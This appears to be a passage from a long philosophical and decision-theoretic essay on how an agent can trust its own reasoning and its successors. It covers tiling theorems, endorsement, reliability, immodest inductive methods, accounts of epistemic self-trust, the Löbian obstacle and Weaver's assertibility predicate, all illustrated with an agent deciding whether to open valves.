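- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.

The proof compares the lock with the actions that leave the agent unmodified. Each line is worth at least as much as the one before.

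1. Use the lock.
2. Pretend to use the lock, and leave the valve shut after a high reading. This is worth the same as line 1, by Fine-Grained Fairness.
3. Take the best unmodifying action tonight, and leave the valve shut after a high reading. Pretending is one of the unmodifying actions, so the best of them is at least as good.
4. Take the best pair of actions, again with an unmodifying one tonight.
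5. Take the best unmodifying action tonight, and after a high reading do whatever the best pair contains. This is the step that needs Faith in Joint Argmax.
6. Take the best unmodifying action tonight, and after a high reading do whatever looks best by itself. This is the same by Action Coordination.
7. Take the best unmodifying action tonight. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that after a high reading it will do what looks best by itself, so we can drop that condition.

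The lock is therefore never strictly better than the best action that leaves the agent unmodified. This result satisfies the Vingean Principle because the agent needs to know only the rule it will use to decide, not whether it will open the valve.

Demski and colleagues still regard Faith in Joint Argmax as too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent doesn't have to know its future action, but it must estimate that action's value as highly as if it had already found the best one. They call this almost a violation of the Vingean Principle.

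The third theorem also assumes trust, because Faith in Joint Argmax limits it to agents that already expect their own maximising to go well. An agent that suspects its calculations go wrong might expect 0 from leaving the valve shut but −2.5 from doing "whatever I calculate to be best". That agent would want a lock, and the theorem does not apply to it. The third theorem still improves on the second, because it uses the agent's knowledge of its decision rule and shows how that knowledge makes a lock unnecessary.

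*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated manuscript, proposes to weaken this assumption by allowing the agent to fall short of the best pair by some amount ε. Line 5 may then be worth up to ε less than line 4, and nothing later in the proof widens the gap, so the agent prefers the lock by at most ε. The manuscript then argues that the gap tends to zero on average as the agent learns, but this requires several further conditions and still allows occasional large errors.

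Two other limits concern what the agent can modify and how it reasons. Limited Self-Modification excludes any action that changes the agent's response to more than one observation. Demski and his co-authors expect to relax this considerably, but not completely, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself and so can't learn from experience whether the change was good. The proof also has the agent form expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 result of Christiano and his colleagues could make such reasoning consistent, but no program could carry it out.

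Logical induction produces computable credences, but the early ones are more or less arbitrary. An updateless agent that took these early credences as its prior would let them govern everything it did later.

It is also unclear what such an agent observes when it changes its mind just by thinking. The natural candidate is its complete list of credences, but a sentence stating the whole list is much longer than any sentence on it, so the agent has no proper credence in that sentence. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor that assigns credences to these long sentences, so that each change of mind counts as conditionalizing on a new list. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this approach, with some further conditions, will lead to a more realistic tiling theorem.

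### Actions that might change the agent

In all these theorems, the agent knows which of its actions would modify it, what each modification would do, and that the modification would work. Real agents rarely know this. A robot that repairs a valve next to its own wiring might damage the wiring, and a person who takes a new job may find a year later that the job has changed how she makes decisions.

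Demski's second paper of 2025, *Communication & Trust*, drops the separate class of self-modifying actions. Instead, the agent believes that every action has some chance of disrupting the computation it uses to decide. Demski considers this an incremental improvement on the first paper.

In the first paper's model, the agent could keep itself intact by avoiding the actions on a known list. Without such a list, it may have to accept some risk to itself whatever it does. Suppose that opening the first of forty valves is worth +5 but has a 1% chance of damaging the agent, and that a damaged agent would open all the others regardless of their gauges. If all the valves are like the one in the table and the 0.9 is accurate, each of the other thirty-nine is worth +2.5 if the agent is undamaged and −10 if it is damaged. The risk of damage from opening the first valve then carries an expected loss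 of 0.01 × 39 × 12.5, or about 4.9, which is almost as large as the gain of 5.

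## Trust in the process that forms beliefs

An agent that fears damage to the way it judges valves must think well of how it judges them now, but this good opinion could take several forms. The agent may be ready to accept whatever conclusions it reaches by its method, or it may believe that the method is usually right. It may have compared the method with others and found none better. Or it may have confidence in itself as the user of the method.

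### Endorsement

Demski's definition of endorsement in *Meaning & Agency* describes the readiness to accept a process's conclusions. Let P₁ be the agent's credences now and P₂ the credences that the process produces. The agent endorses the process about a claim A if, for every value p that the process might give A,

P₁(A | "P₂(A) = p") = p

In Demski's example, Alice and Bob both give a coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads. After the toss, Bob looks at the coin and Alice doesn't. If Alice supposes that Bob is now nearly certain of heads, then under that supposition she is nearly certain too, so she endorses his belief although her own credence is still 0.5. Demski points out that if people could endorse only the opinions they already had, they could never improve.

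The quotation marks in the formula show that Alice treats Bob's credence as a fact about the world that she has to interpret, like the position of a needle on a gauge. If the needle points to 7, she has no credence to adopt until she knows that 7 stands for 0.7.

If P₂ is the agent's own credences tomorrow, the formula is the reflection principle. Van Fraassen held that rational agents must satisfy it, but Demski uses the formula to describe a relation that may or may not hold. He thinks it would be irrational to endorse the beliefs one expects to have when drunk.

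Endorsement depends on the agent's present conditional credences. Demski reserves the word "deference" for adopting a conclusion after learning it. An agent can tell fairly accurately whether it endorses tomorrow's judgements by examining those credences. It is harder to know whether it will defer to tomorrow's judgements, because it might plan tonight to accept a credence of 0.95 and then balk when it sees the number.

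### One process and its many conclusions

If an agent endorses a process about every claim, its trust in the process is, in a sense, just its trust in each belief the process might produce, since the formula contains only claims and credences. But "every claim" includes claims about many valves at once, and an agent can agree with a process about each valve separately while disagreeing with it about all of them together.

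Suppose forty valves come from one batch. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the batch is good and every valve is safe, and a 10% chance that it is bad and none is. The process does not account for the common origin, so it assigns each valve a credence of 0.9 and treats the valves as independent. The agent agrees with the process about any single valve, but the process's credence that all forty are safe is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015, while the agent's is 0.9. The agent would never notice this disagreement if it examined the process's conclusions only one valve at a time.

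An agent can also endorse a useless process. Suppose a gauge is stuck and shows 0.9 for every valve. If the agent already thinks nine valves in ten are safe, the reading leaves its credence at 0.9, which is all that endorsement requires. The agent still has no reason to consult the gauge.

In other cases, endorsement seems to require too much. One reader of Demski's essay pointed out that if Alice plays chess better than Bob, she won't endorse his moves, however good a player he is. Likewise, an agent that can see a crack in a valve won't endorse a process that works only from gauge readings, even if the process is excellent. Demski suggests judging the process from a more limited point of view, with less information or less time to think. The agent can ask whether it would accept the process's credence if it hadn't seen the crack. This seems a good way to recognise a competent process that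 knows less than the agent, but the result depends on what the agent chooses to set aside.

The formula gives only a yes or a no, so Demski also suggests a way to compare two processes. If Alice would still endorse Carol after learning what Bob concluded, but would not still endorse Bob after learning what Carol concluded, then she trusts Carol more. He didn't check whether this puts processes in a consistent order, and a reader found that it doesn't. We can adapt the reader's counterexample to a valve that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe and three indicators that each read "safe" or "unsafe":

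- The red indicator is wrong a quarter of the time.
- The blue indicator is wrong once in a hundred times, independently of the red one.
- The green indicator reads "unsafe" exactly when the blue one is wrong, whatever the state of the valve.

An agent that sees red and green follows red, because green alone carries no information about the valve. An agent that sees red and blue follows blue. But an agent that sees blue and green should do the opposite of what blue indicates whenever green reads "unsafe". So the agent trusts blue more than red and red more than green, but green can still change whether it follows blue.

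A process can produce more conclusions than an agent could ever consider one by one. The agent's readiness to accept any particular conclusion must therefore follow from a general opinion of the process. The obvious candidate is a belief that the process is reliable.

### Reliable about what?

In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), the epistemologist Richard Foley distinguishes trust in one's opinions from trust in the faculties, practices and methods that generate them, and holds that trust in one tends to transfer to the other. Someone who trusts her eyesight will usually trust what she sees. But the transfer can fail, as when the valve agent trusts its method but doubts last week's conclusions because someone entered the wrong service dates.

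A claim that a process is reliable must specify the cases it covers. Suppose our agent judged 100 valves safe, each with 0.9 confidence, and 70 of them were safe. Of the 60 dry valves, 54 were safe, and of the 40 wet valves, 16 were safe. The method was right 90% of the time about dry valves and 40% of the time about wet ones. If the next valve is wet, the overall figure of 70% is badly misleading.

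The agent could look at narrower classes, such as wet valves with new seals. But the narrower the class, the fewer past cases it contains, and the narrowest class contains only the next valve, about which the method is either right or wrong. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the generality problem. The method doesn't determine which class to use, but the decision the agent has to make often helps to settle it. If the agent is deciding whether to use the method on tomorrow's forty valves, and expects half of them to be wet, the relevant figure is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%. If it is deciding whether to use the method on one wet valve, the relevant figure is 40%.

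The agent must also decide what counts as success. Lipton's *Tracking Track Records* discusses two arguments that reach opposite conclusions from the history of science. The miracle argument is that scientific theories are true, since their truth best explains why their predictions succeed. The disaster argument is that present and future theories are false, since past ones turned out to be false. Success means accurate prediction in the first argument and truth in the second, and a theory can predict well and still be false.

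An agent can consistently trust a process in general but distrust it on a particular question, even after settling on a class of cases and a standard of success. Suppose that one valve in a thousand has a hidden flaw, and that a detector is right 99% of the time for both flawed and sound valves. Of 100,000 valves, 100 have the flaw, and the detector flags 99 of these. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 sound valves, which is 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 flags are correct, or about 9%. The agent can rightly believe that the detector is 99% reliable and that any given flag is probably a mistake.

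The agent may also know that a process does badly in one area. In *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2013) argues that we have to trust our emotions in general, because many of our beliefs depend on them. She adds that she has learned not to trust her anger very much and doesn't trust her jealousy at all.

A more basic objection to the reliability account is that an agent may trust its reasoning without having any belief about reliability. A young child draws conclusions confidently and has probably never wondered how often they are right. The philosopher Shea describes a simpler "feeling of reliability" that attaches to a step in reasoning. The feeling is about the reasoning process, but a thinker can have it without reflecting on that process or attributing anything to herself. It could explain how a thought that merely causes another thought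 differs from a premise from which a conclusion seems to follow. A defender of the reliability account could accept such feelings as an early form of the belief. But the valve agent can't learn from a feeling whether the relevant figure is 70% or 40%, so it still needs the belief when it decides whether to rely on its method.

### Methods that come out best by their own estimate

The agent could ask only whether any other method would be better than its own, without asking how reliable its own is. David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) begins with someone looking for a method to trust. A method, for Lewis, is a systematic way of letting evidence govern degrees of belief. We can write it as a function C that assigns every hypothesis h a number C(h | e) on any evidence e. You trust the method if your credence in h, given e, is C(h | e).

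To choose the most accurate method, you have to estimate how accurate each one is, and you already need a method to do that. Lewis compares this to having several consumer magazines that each rank consumer magazines, where you would have to know which to read to find out which to read. He calls a method *immodest* if, when we use it to estimate the accuracy of all the competing methods, none gets a better estimate than the method itself.

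Let us see how this works for a single claim. An agent with credence 0.7 in A has to report a number x, and its penalty is the squared error of x. The penalty it expects is

0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = (x − 0.7)² + 0.21

An agent that has credence c and reports x expects a penalty of (x − c)² + c(1 − c). This is smallest when x = c, so the agent expects to do best by reporting its own credence. For example, an agent with credence 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.22 if it reports 0.8.

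The agent therefore passes the test whatever its credence is, even if that credence has nothing to do with the facts. Suppose that only 20% of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.7 are true:

| Number reported | Penalty the agent expects | Average penalty it would get |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Of these numbers, 0.2 would do best, but the agent estimates that 0.7 is the best and 0.2 is by far the worst. It gets this wrong because it judges the alternatives with the same mistaken credence it uses to judge the claims.

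Lewis writes that "Immodesty is too easy to come by." He borrows an extreme case from the philosopher Stephen Barker, in which a fortune-teller looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

He still thinks that a method must be immodest to deserve trust. Suppose you trust a method, and it yields a higher estimate of accuracy for another method than for itself. If you want accuracy, you should follow that estimate and switch, so your trust in the first method can't last. Immodesty resembles tiling, since an agent that rates its own method highest has no reason, as far as accuracy goes, to replace it. In both cases, the method may persist only because the agent uses it to judge possible replacements.

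Whether a method is immodest also depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between x and the truth instead of the squared difference. An agent with credence 0.7 then expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.7 − 0.4x, which is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but 0.3 for reporting 1. By this measure, the agent should prefer a method that exaggerates.

Lewis found that the test can also be too strict. He applied it to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied, in which a number λ sets how cautiously one learns from a sample. If valves are either safe or unsafe, you add λ imaginary valves, half of them safe, to those you have observed. Your credence that the next valve is safe is the proportion of safe valves in this enlarged sample. If you have observed one valve and it was safe, your credence is 2/3 when λ is 2. When λ is 0, you add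 no imaginary valves and are certain that the next one is safe.

Lewis measured accuracy as Carnap had, using squared errors in estimates of how common each kind of thing is. He proved that, for any given evidence, exactly one λ-method is immodest. If the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, that method is the one with λ = 0, which makes you certain about the second valve after observing the first. Rejecting it for this reason would leave no acceptable λ-method. Lewis thought this was worse than ordinary scepticism, because we would have good reasons against every method rather than just lacking a good reason for any. He kept the requirement of immodesty and preferred to give up Carnap's measure of accuracy.

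Stephen Spielman proposed that estimates of accuracy should disregard circumstances the evidence has ruled out. *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Lewis's reply, reports Spielman's proof that with this change every λ-method is immodest on any evidence. The test, which had selected a single and sometimes absurd method, now excluded none. Neither version of the test helps us identify reliable λ-methods.

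One might also doubt that immodesty is necessary. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in A and knows that a long calculation, which it hasn't done, would settle whether A is true. It expects a penalty of 0.21 for its own method and 0 for a method that does the calculation, so its own method isn't immodest. But there is nothing wrong with its credence, because it can't report the result of a calculation it hasn't done. Lewis's argument still has some force, since an agent that wants accuracy and has the resources to do the calculation should do it. Immodesty is a reasonable requirement only if we compare the agent's method with others that it could use now.

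### Oneself or one's faculties

So far, the agent has assessed its process much as it would assess anyone else's. Some philosophers think that self-trust involves something more personal.

Foley considers self-trust from the perspective of an agent who wants accurate and comprehensive beliefs and wants to be invulnerable to her own criticism. On his view, she is rational if her opinions and methods can withstand her own most severe scrutiny. Foley accepts that someone can meet this standard and be wrong about nearly everything. First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws* quotes him as allowing that even a brain in a vat, with massively unreliable opinions, can be rational in this sense. He replies that he is describing rationality from the agent's own perspective, and that she can't step outside her faculties to check them. This is a fair defence of his account of rationality, but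 it means that we can't infer that an agent is reliable from the fact that her self-trust survives her own criticism.

Keith Lehrer, another epistemologist, argues from self-trust. If an agent accepts that it is trustworthy in what it accepts, it can conclude that each particular thing it accepts is reasonable to accept. One objection is that a generally trustworthy agent can still be untrustworthy about a particular claim, as the detector was about flaws. Lehrer's argument is compatible with this if its conclusion is only that the claim is reasonable to accept unless something counts against it.

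Zagzebski defines self-trust as having the same confidence in our faculties that we would have if we could show, without circular reasoning, that they were reliable. She divides it into assuming that our faculties are reliable and actually relying on them. Someone might believe that a source is reliable but not rely on it, either because she uses another source or because she forms no belief on the matter. But she can't do this with all her faculties at once, because she would have none left to use.

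A person who trusts her faculties can still find mistakes, because her mental states may conflict. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, gives the example of seeming to remember that she turned off the sprinklers, then hearing them come on and giving up the memory. Less obvious conflicts require what she calls conscientiousness, which means using our faculties as well as we can to reach the truth.

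Jensen Alex, Valerie Joly Chock, Kyle Mallard and Jonathan Matheson objected that a person can remove a conflict in more than one way, and that some ways lead away from the truth. A father who can't bear to believe that his son died in a war could give up every belief that conflicts with his son's being alive. Zagzebski replies that the father would have to keep inventing reasons why sources he had always trusted were now wrong. He would not be conscientious, because he would be trying to protect his belief rather than to believe what is true.

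Her reply works well for the father, who keeps getting evidence that his son is dead. It works less well for someone whose prejudice comes from the people around her, because she may reflect carefully and find no conflict. Zagzebski acknowledges this and argues that it makes trust in people outside one's community more important. In her view, consistency already requires some trust in other people. I discover by using my faculties that other people have the same ones, and I have no reason to think mine are generally better. So if I assume mine are reliable, I must assume theirs are too.

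This argument also shows that trust in faculties alone has little to do with the *self*, since other people's faculties deserve the same confidence. Dormandy (2020), in *Epistemic Self-Trust*, argues that such accounts describe only reliance. She quotes Zagzebski's comparison of trusting oneself to trusting one's car, and finds it hard to reconcile with what Foley and Zagzebski write about rationality. Neither wants to license every belief a person's faculties produce, so Foley requires critical self-reflection and Zagzebski requires conscientiousness. A person does both with her faculties, by deciding which questions to ask, how to weigh conflicting evidence, whether to think for longer, and whether to get glasses. Dormandy concludes that the person relies on herself as well as on her eyesight and memory.

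On Dormandy's account, trusting oneself takes more than relying on oneself. Someone who trusts herself also acts on the supposition that she will come through because she cares about her own needs, and she expects this of herself. If she makes a careless mistake in her research, she may feel that she has let herself down. Dormandy contrasts her with a child who does only as much homework as he thinks he must. He relies on himself to finish it, but he doesn't care whether he learns anything. Dormandy argues that self-trust usually works better than mere reliance, because people who care about getting something right take more trouble over it, and treating oneself as trustworthy encourages one to be trustworthy.

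One might object that the "self" in this account is just another set of faculties. A person uses her attention and judgement to decide whether to think for longer, and these may be as unreliable as her memory. Dormandy can agree that the managing depends on faculties but still hold that it makes a difference. A person can recognise that she stopped checking too soon, hold herself responsible, and check for longer next time, which she can't expect of her eyesight.

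However, the reply doesn't show that people who trust themselves are more reliable. Someone can care a great deal about the truth, hold herself to high standards, and still misread the gauge. There are also bad forms of self-trust. Tanesini (2019), in *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust*, counts positive feelings and confidence in one's willpower as part of self-trust, along with reliance on one's faculties. She distinguishes a beneficial form, confident optimism, from arrogant, timid and servile forms.

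### What counts as a reason to think again

Karen Jones also describes self-trust as an attitude, but one that doesn't need Dormandy's relationship of care. In *From Group Scaffolded Individual Self-Trust to Group Self-Trust* (2021), she calls it optimism about one's own intellectual abilities. This optimism consists partly in what a person tends to treat as a reason to revise a judgement, revisit it, defer to someone else, or withhold judgement, so it is more than a feeling. People who trust themselves too much seldom see such reasons, while people in a crisis of self-trust see them everywhere. For Jones, self-trust is well calibrated if it leads someone to recognise the good reasons and ignore the spurious ones.

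Two agents can therefore hold the same beliefs about their own reliability and trust themselves to different degrees. Suppose two inspectors both know they are right about dry valves 90% of the time. One closes the file after checking the gauge. The other reopens it whenever a colleague frowns. On Jones's account, the second inspector trusts himself less, although he knows he is just as reliable as the first.

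Because Jones explains self-trust through this pattern, she can apply her account to groups, which have no feelings. She describes a university committee that develops policy in response to justice claims by First Nation staff and students. It begins with the wrong membership and gives too little authority to lived experience. After listening to its First Nation members, it changes both its membership and the way it combines their views. In Jones's view, the committee came to believe it couldn't trust itself and then made itself more trustworthy. A group can also trust itself as a whole while its members distrust one another on some subjects, for instance because it has a good way of combining their views.

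Jones observed that people's self-trust responds slowly and imperfectly when they change their minds about their own reliability, and took this as a sign that self-trust is an attitude rather than a belief. The philosopher Nancy Daukas suggested that such people may instead have deep beliefs that contradict what they say about themselves. A woman who has lived with sexism might sincerely say that she is a competent judge while still believing, deep down, that she isn't. In *Response to Nancy Daukas*, Jones (2012) concedes that she had overlooked this other explanation.

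Bets might help tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the inspector who reopens his files can bet at even odds that at least seven of his next ten judgements about dry valves will be right. If he secretly believes he is a poor judge, he should refuse. If he believes in his record but sees reasons for doubt everywhere, he might take the bet and still reopen the files. The test isn't conclusive, because the same doubts could also make him hesitate to bet.

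## Where the three readings come apart

An agent that thinks well of its method will usually accept the method's conclusions and act on them, so trust in its beliefs, trust in action and trust in the process often go together. They separate in each of these cases:

| Case | Trust in beliefs | Trust in action | Trust in the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's method is right 60% of the time, and the alternative is a coin toss | No, it expects four verdicts in ten to be false | Yes | Only compared with the coin |
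| The agent holds 100 independent claims at 0.99 each | In each claim, but not in all of them together | Depends on whether a single error ruins the plan | Yes |
| The agent learns that someone implanted one of its convictions | Yes, if the conviction persists | Perhaps | No |
| A logical agent acts only on what it has proved | In each sentence it has proved, but it can't prove that its system is sound | It acts on its own proofs but won't hand over to an equal successor | It uses the process but can't vouch for it |
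| A logical agent also acts on sentences it has proved to be "assertible" | It holds that its theorems are assertible, not that they are true | Yes, even on proofs it hasn't seen | Yes, in a weakened sense |
| A troll will blow up a bridge under any agent with an inconsistent logic | Yes | It follows its proof and stays off the bridge | It treats crossing as a sign that its logic is inconsistent |

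### Acting on a method that is often wrong

Suppose the agent has to open one of two valves. The correct one gains 10, and the other loses 10. The agent's method picks the correct valve 60% of the time, and the only alternative is a coin toss. Following the method gains an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 per choice, while the coin toss averages 0. The agent should therefore follow its method every time, even though it expects to be wrong in four choices out of ten.

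An agent can trust its method without believing the method's answers. If the method selects the left valve, the agent can assign that answer a 0.6 chance of being correct and stand by that credence. But if someone asked whether the left valve was the correct one, a plain yes would mislead them.

With the payoffs from the original valve example, a 0.6 chance of safety makes opening worth 50 × 0.6 − 40 = −10, so the same agent would leave the valve shut, even though its opinion of the method is no lower than before. An observer who sees an agent follow its method can infer that the agent prefers the method to the alternatives, but not that the agent thinks the method is good.

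Christiano's agent, which had to choose between deducing and guessing, could make the same comparison if it had credences. If it gave its deduction engine a 60% chance of picking the correct valve, the engine would be worth running as long as the energy used lowered the agent's payoff by less than 2. The agent would not have to prove □φ → φ for any φ.

### A hundred claims at 0.99

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.99 in each of 100 independent claims, and its credences are well calibrated. The chance that all the claims are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37. The agent stands by each claim but thinks at least one is probably false.

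These credences are coherent. A problem arises only if we also want to say what the agent believes outright. Suppose it believes any claim to which it gives a credence of at least 0.99. Once it has 459 such claims, its credence that at least one is false also exceeds 0.99, so it believes each of the 459 claims and also believes that at least one is false. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after an author who stands by every sentence of her book but apologises in the preface for the mistakes it must contain. An agent that uses only credences avoids the contradiction, but we then have to say whether "its beliefs" means each one or all of them together.

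The difference matters when the agent acts. If it can open 100 valves separately, opening each one is worth 50 × 0.99 − 40 = 9.5, so it should open them all, for an expected gain of 950. But suppose the valves are connected, so that the agent gains 1,000 if all of them are safe and loses 4,000 if any is unsafe. Opening them is then worth about 0.366 × 1,000 − 0.634 × 4,000, or −2,170. The agent would need a credence of about 0.998 in each valve before it should open the connected set. Its credences and method are the same in both cases, so refusing to open the connected valves doesn't show that it distrusts either.

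### A conviction that someone else put there

An agent can also be confident of a claim but put no trust in the process that made it confident. Suppose it is 95% sure that valve 12 is unsafe, and then learns that a technician implanted this belief. Its other evidence makes the valve 90% likely to be safe.

What the agent should now believe depends on how the technician chose the conviction. If she drew the valve's number from a hat, the conviction carries no information about the valve, and the agent should go back to being 90% confident that the valve is safe and open it. If she implanted the result of an inspection, and her inspections are right 95% of the time for safe and unsafe valves alike, the conviction is good evidence. Combined with the agent's earlier evidence that the valve is safe, it should leave the agent about 68% confident that the valve is unsafe. The agent still believes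 that the valve is unsafe, but now because it trusts the technician's inspection.

The conviction might also persist after the agent learns about the hat, as a fear of spiders can persist in someone who knows they are harmless. The agent is then sure that valve 12 is unsafe, but also thinks it would have been just as sure if the valve were safe. These opinions are consistent, since the technician may have happened to draw an unsafe valve, but the agent trusts the belief without trusting its source. It may be able to ignore the conviction when deciding what to do, as it would a broken gauge's reading, and open the valve anyway. Whether it still believes the valve is unsafe depends on whether belief is what the agent feels sure of or what it relies on.

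An agent may have trouble telling whether a belief came from its own reasoning or from someone else. *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post by Fallenstein, discusses when one reasoning program can rely on another. A reader of the post describes a program that finds a proof of X, writes "a proof of X exists" to its hard drive, and finds the note after a restart. The reader asks how we could distinguish this program from one whose creator had put the note there. The program can't tell from the note alone, so it has to find the proof again or know something about who else could have written to the drive.

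### Is it a mistake to define trust so that an agent can't trust itself?

Morgan Rogers argues in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that a logical agent never had to prove its own soundness. A formal system manipulates symbols, which refer to valves only if something links them to valves. The system is sound under an interpretation if its rules never lead from truths about valves to falsehoods, so soundness depends on the interpretation as well as the rules. Rogers gives the example of a chess-playing agent that doesn't know castling is legal. It can follow its own rules without error and still reach false conclusions about the game.

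Rogers argues that no agent can justify its reasoning from first principles, and that Löb's theorem is a roundabout route to Hume's problem of induction. In his view, whenever an agent applies a conclusion to the world, it assumes that its reasoning is sound. Because this assumption concerns the link between the agent's formal system and the world, Rogers keeps it outside the system, where the agent can hold it with less than certainty and revise it after mistakes. He then extends the assumption to other agents. An agent that expects its own proofs to hold true in the world should expect the same of any proof in the same system, whatever its source.

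Demski objected in the comments on the post that if L is the agent's system, adding the assumption that L is sound only repeats the step from T to T+1. The agent could then trust agents that use L, but not agents that use its own enlarged system, so it could not trust itself. Rogers replied that the successor's further assumptions don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in L. Demski answered that a successor limited to L would be less capable than the agent, and that if the agent also used only L to make decisions, it could not prove that handing over to the successor was acceptable. The Löbian obstacle would remain in either case.

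Rogers and Demski disagreed mainly about how to define "trust". Rogers thought that any definition on which an agent fails to trust itself must be faulty. He wrote that he certainly trusted his own logical reasoning, and that an agent that didn't would waste a lot of time second-guessing its actions. Demski took trust to mean willingly relying on another to perform critical tasks. That definition doesn't guarantee that an agent trusts itself, so if a purely logical agent fails to, he saw this as a reason to reject the agent's design rather than the definition.

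Demski also kept asking what Rogers's agent would do differently. Rogers accepted Löb's theorem and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proofs, and said that his agent wouldn't change its reasoning. Demski compared the assumption of soundness to a talisman in the agent's back pocket. If the agent neither reasons nor acts differently because of the assumption, it still won't hand over the valves.

Rogers regarded the decision to hand over to a successor as a separate matter. The successor that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe acts only on proofs, so Rogers thought the obstacle they raised concerned only whether its reasoning was sound. It seemed to him a different and much more general problem whether a subordinate will act on sound reasoning in a way one approves of.

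Rogers is right that agents use their reasoning without first proving it sound. The logical agent does this whenever it acts on a finished proof. But his argument does not extend to the forty valves that the agent wants to leave to a successor. The agent acts only on proofs, and it has none for these valves. An assumption outside the system makes no difference unless the rule for acting refers to it, so Rogers's proposal needs a new rule of action.

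### Alief and belief

To find out where they disagreed, Demski borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Tamar Gendler. In a 2008 paper, Gendler coined the word *alief* for an automatic, habitual response that can conflict with what someone believes. Visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, but many tremble when they step onto it. In Gendler's terms, they alieve that they are in danger.

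Demski adapted the word "alief" for agents that reason by logic. Such an agent's aliefs are the axioms and theorems that inform its actions, and its beliefs are those it explicitly endorses. He compared this to the difference between knowing how to ride a bicycle and being able to explain how it works. A chess-playing robot alieves the rules because it plays by them, but it may have no opinion about whether they are the right rules.

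An agent built on a system T therefore alieves T. By Löb's theorem, it can't also believe T, in the sense of endorsing everything T proves. If trusting an agent requires believing what that agent alieves, an agent built on T can't trust itself. Demski's logical agent is thus the reverse of Gendler's visitors, who believe something they don't alieve. Demski allowed that people can believe something without alieving it, which also seems to happen in some patients whose actions don't match their confidence.

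Rogers and Demski still had difficulty agreeing on what the new words meant. Rogers proposed that an agent's beliefs are what it can prove in L, and that its aliefs are those beliefs plus its assumptions about how L bears on the world. Demski thought this was almost the opposite of his own definition, on which aliefs are whatever the agent's built-in system proves. He then saw a way to reconcile the two definitions. If L is a system that the agent endorses, as people endorse Peano Arithmetic, then the further assumptions must belong to some other part of the agent, which is the part it really runs on. Rogers answered that he had made beliefs a subset of aliefs, as he thought Demski wanted. Demski admitted that he had confused himself and wondered whether they needed three levels instead of two.

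Demski later conceded that he had invented a large disagreement. He also thought he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, since Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had claimed only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one. But he didn't say that Rogers had solved the problem, and wrote that he still hadn't understood the approach.

Alief covers only part of trust in action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent alieves T and acts on T's proofs today, but it can't leave its later self free to act on proofs it hasn't found yet. Watching the agent open valves would not reveal this limit.

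### Acting on a proof without claiming that it is true

Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, had already proposed a new rule of action. He imagines a machine that may perform an action once it has verified a sentence such as "valve 7 is safe". Its assistant, which reasons in the same formal system, T, reports that it has proved the sentence. The machine can prove that the assistant reasons correctly in T, but it still can't conclude that the valve is safe. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. Even if the machine itself proves that "valve 7 is safe" is provable, it may be unable to act if the proof of the sentence is too long to write out.

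A simple remedy is to let the machine open valve 7 if it has proved either that the valve is safe or that "valve 7 is safe" is provable. This changes only what the machine is allowed to act on, so its beliefs still don't include the claim that whatever T proves is true.

Weaver shows that this isn't enough:

- **Every instance.** The machine may act only if no valve in an endless series is unsafe. It has proved that, for every number n, "valve n is safe" is provable. But it can't conclude that every valve is safe, or that "every valve is safe" is provable.
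- **Either way.** The machine has proved "valve 7 is safe, or it is provable that valve 7 is safe". Opening the valve seems justified in both cases, but the machine may have proved neither half by itself.

Like the agent with 100 claims, the machine in the first case accepts each claim but not all of them together. But the agent doubts that all its claims are true because small risks of error add up, while each of the machine's claims could be certain.

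Weaver's full proposal adds a word to the system, "assertible", which applies to a sentence that has a perfect rational justification. For every sentence φ, the system has an axiom stating that if φ is true, then φ is assertible. Weaver leaves out the converse, that if φ is assertible, then φ is true, because adopting it would mean accepting all justifications at once, including those that depend on the converse itself.

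The extended system can then prove a single sentence stating that all its theorems are assertible. The proof goes through three steps:

1. One special axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. The special axiom is assertible too, because the system has it as an axiom and whatever holds is assertible.
2. If X and "if X, then Y" are both assertible, then Y is assertible.
3. Every line of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines in this way, so every theorem is assertible.

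The system can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's or Löb's theorem, because the system can't in general infer φ from "φ is assertible". To avoid contradictions, Weaver also drops the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

His new rule of action is that if φ permits an action, so does "φ is assertible". The machine can now open valve 7 when the assistant reports a proof that it is safe, since the machine can prove that whatever the assistant proves is assertible. The rule also covers the two harder cases. If "valve n is safe" is assertible for every n, then "every valve is safe" is assertible. And if either valve 7 is safe or "valve 7 is safe" is assertible, then "valve 7 is safe" is assertible.

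Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true of the natural numbers, the extended system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or that such a sentence is assertible. It isn't enough for the original axioms to be consistent. If we start from Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, the extended system proves that "0 = 1" is assertible, although it never proves 0 = 1. The machine would then have permission to do anything that "0 = 1" permits.

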